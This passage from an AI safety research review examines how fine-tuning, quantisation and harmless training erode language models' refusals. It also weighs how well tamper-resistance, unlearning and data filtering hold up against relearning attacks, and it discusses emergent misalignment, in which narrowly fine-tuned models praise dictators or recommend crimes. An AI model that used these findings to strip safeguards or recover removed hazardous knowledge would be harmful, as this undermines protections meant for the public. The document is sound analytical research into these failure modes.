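a formula that Peng and colleagues use to justify treating random directions as perpendicular. For 6.7 billion weights it gives about 0.00001. The harmful updates' cosine is about 65 times that, and the supposedly random one is nearly 900 times. If Yang and colleagues instead averaged the cosines of single weight matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, chance would give about 0.0002, and the harmful updates would still be three times above it. Either way, the harmful updates are less perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance predicts.

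The random value is strangely stable, staying between 0.00848 and 0.00849 across six comparisons. The size of a single random cosine typically varies by about three quarters of its average, so averages this stable would each require around three million independent draws. More likely, the random changes all shared a component with the alignment direction, which could happen if the noise was not centred on zero.

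Being perpendicular to the alignment direction does not indicate that a weight change is dangerous. In billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones along which Peng and colleagues found wide basins. If all perpendicular changes were dangerous, random noise would remove refusals as quickly as harmful training does.

Yang and colleagues built a defence called AsFT on this idea. While the model trains on a customer's data, AsFT penalises the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction. On average, across training sets with between zero and 20 per cent harmful examples, harmful replies fell from 21.5 to 4.1 per cent, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 84 per cent.

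AsFT may work simply by limiting the length of ΔW. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, the perpendicular part that AsFT penalises contains nearly all of any ordinary update. This would also explain why penalising only the part along the alignment direction did not reduce harmful replies. Comparing AsFT with an ordinary penalty on the whole length of ΔW would show how much the alignment direction contributes. AsFT works during fine-tuning, so it can't protect published weights from someone who fine-tunes them without it.

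### Tamper-resistant training

Any protection for published weights has to be built into the model before release. One such defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. When Hossain and colleagues attacked its published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the worst StrongREJECT harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model. But the defence had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18, mostly through wrong answers and partly through answers in the wrong format. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, so the lower harmfulness may partly reflect lower ability.

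Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences to three models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from at least 0.38 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. Their version of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

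Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outside researchers run the attacks. Even if the larger numbers held up, they would measure how long the search takes, since a defence can make each step less effective without moving the nearest unsafe model farther away.

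Some defences help against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data, a tuned version of Booster lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they tuned. Nobody can enforce such limits once weights are published, and an attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place and that methods without gradients can reach it.

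### Flattening the loss

If the loss is flatter, the weights should have to move farther to do the same damage. Booster applies this idea to harmful data by reducing how much a simulated harmful training step lowers the loss on harmful examples. Booster fails against the full attack, which shows that flattening the loss around the released model doesn't prevent later steps from lowering the loss on harmful examples.

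Adding noise to the weights during pretraining had a clearer effect on general language ability. In the experiment with 127 million weights, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one after moving each model's weights a distance of 3.9 along its fine-tuning direction.

| Fine-tuning data | Loss, ordinary pretraining | Loss, pretraining with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 8.53 | 6.69 |
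| Mathematics | 7.64 | 4.57 |
| Code | 8.07 | 5.18 |

For weight changes of the same size, the flatter model loses less of what it had learned, so it takes a larger change to do the same damage. But an attacker searches for a direction that damages refusals and little else, and this experiment doesn't test whether flattening increases the distance the weights must move in such a direction.

### Filtering the pretraining data

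A model that never learned dangerous material should be farther from a model that knows it than a model that knows it but refuses to discuss it. Deep Ignorance tested this by removing hazardous biology from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtered model learned the missing material more slowly during fine-tuning than an unfiltered model did.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that much of this difference depends on how the weights are scaled. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) multiplied one set of attention weights by α and divided another by α, which leaves the model's initial outputs unchanged but alters gradient descent. In the original coordinates, this is equivalent to dividing the step size by α² for the first set and multiplying it by α² for the second. With α = 2, the first set learns a quarter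 as fast and the second four times as fast.

They fine-tuned both models on multiple-choice biology questions for 293 steps, three times each, with and without rescaling. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column gives the median number of steps to reach 60 per cent on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions | New questions | Steps to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
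| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling lets the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions, and can make the unfiltered model the slower of the two. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for scaling. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model is still six points behind the unfiltered one, but the gap could be chance because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of up to five points. The experiment used plain gradient descent, and other optimisers respond differently to rescaling.

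Rescaling a model's weights to slow recovery is not a useful defence, because an attacker can undo the rescaling in one pass over the affected weights, without training. A guarantee about recovery time must therefore hold for the equivalent version of the model that recovers fastest.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery. Suppose a model's last layer multiplies a set of features by weights W and adds a constant. Setting W to zero gives the same output for every input, so the output contains no information about the removed task. But the features remain, and in one case a single gradient step on the right examples restores the task. Filtering is more thorough because it can also keep the model from learning useful features, but the model may still learn many of them from safe data.

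### Distance and removed knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, and a relearning attack is an attempt to restore it with a little fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that moving the weights farther from the original model makes the knowledge harder to recover. If so, the distance between the original and unlearned models would be an easily computed test of robustness to relearning.

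The original model has the knowledge, so the distance to it is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest model that has it. Moving the weights a long way from the original raises this limit, but another model with the same knowledge could still be close by.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tested the proposal on 30 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights. The rank correlation between a model's distance from the original and the amount of forgotten text an attack recovered was −0.36, so recovery was only somewhat weaker at greater distances. Excluding models made with the paper's own method weakened the correlation to −0.10, and among the larger models it was positive.

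The apparent link between distance and resistance to relearning comes mostly from a difference between two kinds of method. In the smaller model, methods that adjust all the weights slightly moved them by less than 1, while methods that set selected weights to zero moved them by 80 to 120 and resisted relearning better. Among the small adjustments, distance had no clear relation to recovery. RMU, a common unlearning method, and NPO moved the weights by similar distances (0.77 and 0.75), but an attack that used both forgotten and ordinary data recovered three times as much after RMU as after NPO.

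Chen, Hsieh and colleagues instead score whether an update is concentrated on weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the rest. This score correlated with recovery at −0.78, although it separates the two kinds of method better than it ranks models within the group of small adjustments. Their explanation is that a weight's gradient is proportional to the input it receives. If an attacker trains only on ordinary data that gives no input to the altered weights, those weights don't move and the knowledge stays hidden. The protection weakens when the attacker also has the forgotten data, because that data reactivates the same inputs.

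Their own method, which removes weights chosen by this principle, resisted relearning best, but the model lost some ability. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and accuracy fell slightly further after an attack with ordinary data. The model's general knowledge score fell from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent.

Damage of this kind can be mistaken for robustness. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Models that had kept their general behaviour regained a lot of hazardous knowledge, with accuracy rising by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour.

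The attacker's data can matter more than distance or the number of steps. In a small test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), training directly on a deleted secret brought it back within one to three gradient steps. This is weak evidence that the secret was still in the model, because the attacker already had the secret and trained on it. When the training text covered the same subject but left out the secret, the edited model gave the secret a probability below 0.3 per cent throughout 50 steps.

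## Training that is not aimed at harm

Most weight changes in practice come from ordinary training, not random noise or deliberate attacks. When a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer questions, the weights follow a gradient that nobody chose to affect refusals. If such training produces unsafe models much more often than random changes do, then training can make unsafe models more likely than chance would, even without any signal about safety.

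### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One epoch of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from about 5 to about 32 per cent, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3 to about 16 per cent.

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and tested it on HEx-PHI, another list of harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 6.2 per cent of these requests and scored 68.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives both percentages after fine-tuning.

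| Method and number of examples | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 100 | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 | 44.8 | 65.3 |

The first row took only 25 gradient steps. Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general knowledge, and after 5,000 examples the model did little better than guessing. The last row is the clearest evidence that refusals can fail without much loss of general knowledge, because the model lost only about three points on MMLU.

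Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues first trained the model on 10,000 refusals, which reduced its attack success rate to zero. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6 per cent.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another harmless set of instructions. The attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and colleagues measured rates of 73.6 and 66.9 per cent for the same two models after training on only 100 Dolly examples. They used a learning rate two and a half times as high and a different list of requests, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

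Harmless training also affects the safety of nearby models in parameter space. Bach and colleagues computed VISAGE scores from 100 random directions and found that the score fell after fine-tuning, from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama. Adding random noise to the weights therefore leads to harmful answers more often in the fine-tuned models than in the originals.

Choosing the examples carefully reduces the damage but does not remove it. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. Even the 100 least similar examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random ones. Bach and colleagues ranked examples by the length of their gradients. Training Qwen on the 20 per cent of examples with the longest gradients led to an attack success rate of 18.4 per cent,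 compared with 5.8 per cent for the 20 per cent closest to the median length. The long gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, unlike the long replies that chat models usually give. An example can therefore weaken refusals because of its format, even if its content has nothing to do with safety.

### Why the gradient was expected to miss

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple geometric argument that harmless fine-tuning should not affect a model's refusals, and explains how that argument could fail.

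They start with a model θ* that already gives the ideal probability to every safe answer. A small change Δθ then lowers the average log-probability of those answers by about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change in each direction of parameter space. Suppose F has d large eigenvalues and the rest are close to zero. Then only movement in the d corresponding directions does much damage, and these directions span what Springer and colleagues call the alignment sensitivity subspace.

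On average, a random direction in n dimensions has only d/n of its squared length in the d-dimensional sensitive subspace. With 1,000 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that fraction is one in seven million. If the gradients of unrelated tasks behave like random directions, they are almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, and training on those tasks should be safe.

However, the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and let H be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives there. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

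θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg.

The first term can lie entirely outside the sensitive subspace while the second points into it. Take a model with two weights, x and y, where only y affects refusals, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L(x, y) = −x + c·x·y.

At the starting point (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. But once x is positive, the loss also slopes in the y direction, and training starts to lower y. For small t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the damage to refusals is λy²/2, it grows as

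λc²t⁴/8.

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This growth is slow at first and then steep, which could explain why a model sometimes keeps refusing for a few training steps and then quickly stops.

The general theorem works the same way. Its key quantity is γ = ‖F^(1/2)·P·Hg‖, where P projects onto the sensitive subspace. If the first gradient is exactly perpendicular to that subspace, the damage is at least about γ²t⁴/8 early in training. Springer and colleagues also multiply this bound by λ, the smallest of the large eigenvalues, but their formal definition of γ already includes F, so the extra factor counts the curvature twice. If the first gradient has a small component ε in the subspace, the bound on the movement is positive only after a time of about 2ε/γ.

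Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is inevitable relies on a theorem that assumes γ is positive. They did not measure γ for any model because doing so would take too much compute. Instead, they used gradients from 100 safe answers to test whether F has only a few large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues did fall off sharply, but partly because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

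They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and gave each weight change an overlap score, essentially ΔWᵀFΔW. With full fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice had higher scores than harmless data, as the theory predicts. But the score did not predict harm reliably. On a scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 ordinary maths problems raised the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score may only mean that the weights moved farther.

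A simpler possibility is that the gradients of harmless data point towards unsafe behaviour from the first step. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf took pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to ordinary questions and computed the direction that most increases the model's preference for the misaligned answer. The first training step on harmless chat had an average cosine of 0.0235 with that direction, which is small but about 2,700 times the typical size for a random direction. Curvature is not needed to explain a drift that begins at the first step, though this test covers misaligned advice rather than refusals.

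### Shared directions

Gradients for different inputs overlap because the inputs use many of the same weights. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a lower bound on spillover, the change that fine-tuning on some inputs causes in a model's outputs on others.

The idea is easiest to see with a single training example. Suppose its gradient points along v, a direction of length one, and a unit step along v changes the output by one. To change that output by r, gradient descent moves the weights a distance r along v. If J_x is the gradient of the output on another input x, that output changes by about r·(J_x·v). The average squared change over the other inputs is therefore r²γ², where

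γ² = average of (J_x·v)².

With several training examples, γ² becomes the smallest such average over all directions that their gradients span. The bound on spillover is then of the order of

(γ·‖r‖/s)²,

where r lists the changes that training has to make and s is the largest factor by which a unit weight change can alter the training outputs.

The bound already accounts for the shortest weight change that fits the examples. Keeping the weights close to those of the original safe model therefore can't prevent spillover into other behaviour if the model still has to learn the new answers and γ is not close to zero.

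The theorem covers non-linear models, but only for squared error, few training examples and small weight changes. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear models and simple non-linear ones. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least overlap. It also does not show whether the other outputs become worse, and spillover could make a model refuse more often.

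Defences that protect a "safety subspace" assume that safety has its own directions in parameter space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

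Keeping only the part of the update along the alignment directions made the maths training more effective, and the harmful training more harmful, than keeping an equal share along random directions. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful data, removing the alignment directions from the update lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. In the aligned models, the main directions of the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than those of the harmful update overlapped with those of the update that reverses alignment.

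One result fits their conclusion less well. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on the mixture, keeping the top quarter of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 1.56, compared with 1.40 for random directions, at the same maths accuracy of 75 per cent. In that model, these directions may contribute somewhat more to the harm than to the useful learning. Overall, the results still suggest that safety-sensitive directions exist but are not specific to safety. If so, useful training can weaken refusals by moving the model's parameters along the directions in which it changes most easily.

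### Lost refusals or lost knowledge

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless training leaves a model able to recognise a harmful request but breaks the link between recognising it and refusing it. They call this link safety routing and locate it in the model's last layers.

Guo and colleagues draw their geometric evidence from the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix built from the gradients of refusals. Safety training had lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold in the output weights of the last layer, while the equivalent eigenvalue for science questions rose 1.2-fold. They conclude that harmless training makes the refusal route sharp and fragile.

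The rise could instead result from the lost refusals. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. This would explain both the fall during safety training and the later rise, but not why the middle layers became flatter after the Alpaca training.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, a method called activation patching. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between refusal and compliance. This is weak evidence about where the damage lies. Only a normalisation and one matrix come after the last layer, so copying its output almost reproduces the safe model's next word wherever the damage began.

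The recovery experiments are more convincing. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. In the model that had first been trained on 10,000 refusals, forcing each reply to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without changing any weights, so the damaged model still had most of what refusal requires.

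### Rounding errors

Quantisation changes the weights without any training. It rounds each weight to one of a set of allowed values, and a 4-bit format has 16 of them. If these are evenly spaced between −0.08 and 0.08, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.0053 and typically by about 0.003. For seven billion weights, the combined change has a Euclidean length of about 258. Each error depends on the weight and the rounding rule, so the errors have a structure that independent random noise lacks.

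Liu and colleagues compared quantisation with Gaussian noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success rates are in per cent, from the HarmBench classifier.

| Change | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7 |

Rounding the weights nearly doubled the attack success rate but harmed ordinary language modelling less than the weakest noise did. In the last two rows, which have the same perplexity, quantisation raised the attack success rate by 15 points, compared with 5 for noise. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the quantised model also rounds its activations and did worse on a set of general tests.

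Liu and colleagues do not establish why rounding affects refusals so much. One possible reason is that many quantisation methods choose the rounding to preserve a model's outputs on a sample of ordinary text, so more of the error could fall on behaviour that the sample rarely includes, such as refusals. A process designed only to preserve language ability would then favour less safe models by accident.

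The 100 extra steps of safety training that helped against noise also cut the rate with 4-bit weights from 21.0 to 9.0 per cent.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow fault can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

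A control experiment used the same insecure code but had the user in the training data request it for a security course. Training on this data mostly did not cause broad misalignment, so the code alone was not responsible. The assistant's intentions, as implied by the data, seem to have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Several of the features that changed most corresponded to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. On this account, the narrow fine-tuning data activates a bad character that the model could already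 imitate.

Nadaf tested the same idea during training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after two instructions, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the activations defined a small persona subspace. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training lowered this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the leading persona direction to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

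The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Blocking weight updates along the same subspace barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6 per cent with the block and 26.7 per cent without it. Controlling a model's behaviour through its activations is therefore different from knowing which weight changes will produce that behaviour.

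*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why the effect is so broad. Soligo and colleagues found that a model could learn to give bad advice on one topic and behave well elsewhere, but only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, training found a broad solution, in which the model behaved badly on other topics too. For a weight change of a given size, the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, and it tolerated random perturbations better.

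An optimiser that only minimises loss would therefore tend to reach the broad solution, even though nothing in the loss rewards harm on other topics. The feature-localisation term in the Scientist AI argument has to account for accidental connections of this kind. But flatness may not fully explain them. Nadaf found no unusually flat direction among those that the misaligned models' updates shared. The total curvature of these shared directions was about seven times that of a random set, whereas the harmful directions that would weaken the Scientist AI bound are flat.

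Emergent misalignment is also less reliable than the original result suggests. When Nadaf trained models on insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version. In the original result, insecure code had produced more misalignment than the educational version. Models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers more often.

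### The angle of the final weight change

Nadaf also measured whether misaligned models had moved in the steepest direction towards misalignment, using three other models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each of 195 pairs of answers, Nadaf computed the cosine between a model's final weight change and the direction from the original weights that most raises the preference for the misaligned answer.

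| Weight change | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| First step, harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step, insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step, the same code with an educational purpose | 0.0179 |
| Whole change, financial advice | 0.0037 |
| Whole change, sports advice | 0.0033 |
| Whole change, medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A cosine of 0.003 is small but far above chance. In a space with about 14 billion dimensions, the cosine with a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.0000086. The cosines for the three final changes are about 320 to 430 times as large.

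If the unsafe set began at a flat boundary, a straight path whose direction had a cosine of 0.003 with the shortest path would be about 330 times as long. A straight path in a typical random direction towards the boundary would be about 117,000 times as long. By this measure, training on bad advice lies between undirected and directed search. However, the true path is not straight, and the steepest direction may change during training.

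A larger cosine does not mean that the training is more dangerous. The first step of training on harmless chat has a higher cosine than the first step on insecure code, and both have higher cosines than the weight changes that produced misaligned models. Nadaf therefore relies on the difference in cosine between insecure code and its educational version, which is only 0.0014 but was positive in 69 per cent of the 75 groups of prompts.

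Harmless training can also move a model in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely, though still rare. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and another on an equal amount of harmless data. The underlying score, the log-probability of misaligned answers, rose by 128 nats in the first model and 115 in the second, but judges found misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time in the first and 1.0 per cent in the second.

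### Reversion to the pretrained model

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away safety training, so the model returns to its pretrained behaviour. Giordani argued for this view of emergent misalignment in *Re-emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Bach and colleagues found some evidence for it in models trained on harmless data. They measured how far each model's output probabilities were from those of the pretrained and aligned versions, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the table, "long gradients" and "median gradients" refer to the two selections of Dolly examples described above.

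| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, long gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples that damaged refusals more also left the outputs closer to the pretrained model's. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so it had reverted only a little. In parts of the final layer, long gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than median-length ones did, but there was no difference in the middle layers.

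Reversion therefore plausibly explains part of the effect of harmless data, but it explains emergent misalignment less well. If training on code only eroded the safety training, the educational version should have done about as much damage as the insecure one, and in the original experiment it did not. The later version of that study, published in *Nature* in 2026, also found the effect in a base model, which has had no safety training.

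Nadaf's results do not show where the bad character comes from. The persona subspace overlaps substantially with a direction that earlier work had linked to the model's assistant character, which safety training may have shaped. Blocking only the part of the subspace outside that overlap still prevented misalignment. But Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already had its safety training, so that training or an earlier stage could have created it.

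The cause of the damage matters for predicting whether other systems will have it. If the damage is mostly a return to unsafe behavior the model had before safety training, a system whose safety does not come from such a late stage would be damaged less. If pretraining on human text makes bad characters easy to reach, any system that learns from such text might have the same problem.

### What this means for low enrichment

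Training ends at an unsafe model with probability E · p, where p is the fraction of neighbours that are unsafe and E is the enrichment. If harmless training often ends at an unsafe model, evidence that p is very small is also evidence that E is very large. For example, if half of all training runs end at unsafe models and p is 10⁻²⁰, E is 5 × 10¹⁹.

Two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a rough lower limit on the enrichment. Random sampling of its LoRA weights at fixed loss put the unsafe fraction below 3.2 per cent. LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples left the same model answering 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. If such training always ended at an unsafe model, and if the two experiments were comparable, the enrichment would be at least 31. They are not fully comparable, because they used different safety tests and LoRA ranks, and Guo and colleagues did not check whether the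 trained model stayed in the loss band used for the sampling.

Training without a signal about harm therefore does not guarantee that enrichment stays small. In these experiments, training affected safety through the format of the answers, the directions that many tasks share, and how easy a broad solution was to learn. An argument that C_bad, the cap on enrichment in the Scientist AI theorem, is small has to show that connections of this kind are weak or absent.

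None of the experiments tests that cap directly. C_bad compares trained Predictors with randomly initialised ones at the same loss, whereas fine-tuning starts from a single model that developers have already made unusually safe. Almost any disturbance could make such a model less safe. The experiments also measure outcomes such as lost refusals and bad advice, rather than the sustained underestimation of risk that would let a dangerous Predictor past its guardrail.

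The training also differs, though less than it may seem. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers meets part of the informal rule for consequence-invariant training, because the loss does not depend on what happens after the model answers. But the chat models had usually been trained earlier with rewards for answers people liked, and fine-tuning teaches them to produce the answers in the data, including the insecure code. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by separating facts from communication acts. If that works, bad data should change what the system believes about the data's author without changing how the system behaves.

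Researchers could test this on a small scale by training two otherwise identical Predictors with a consequence-invariant method, one on ordinary records and one with added records of people writing insecure code or giving bad advice. They would compare the two at equal loss on questions about harm whose answers are known. If the second Predictor underestimated harm on unrelated topics, labelling the text as communication would not have stopped the narrow fault from spreading.
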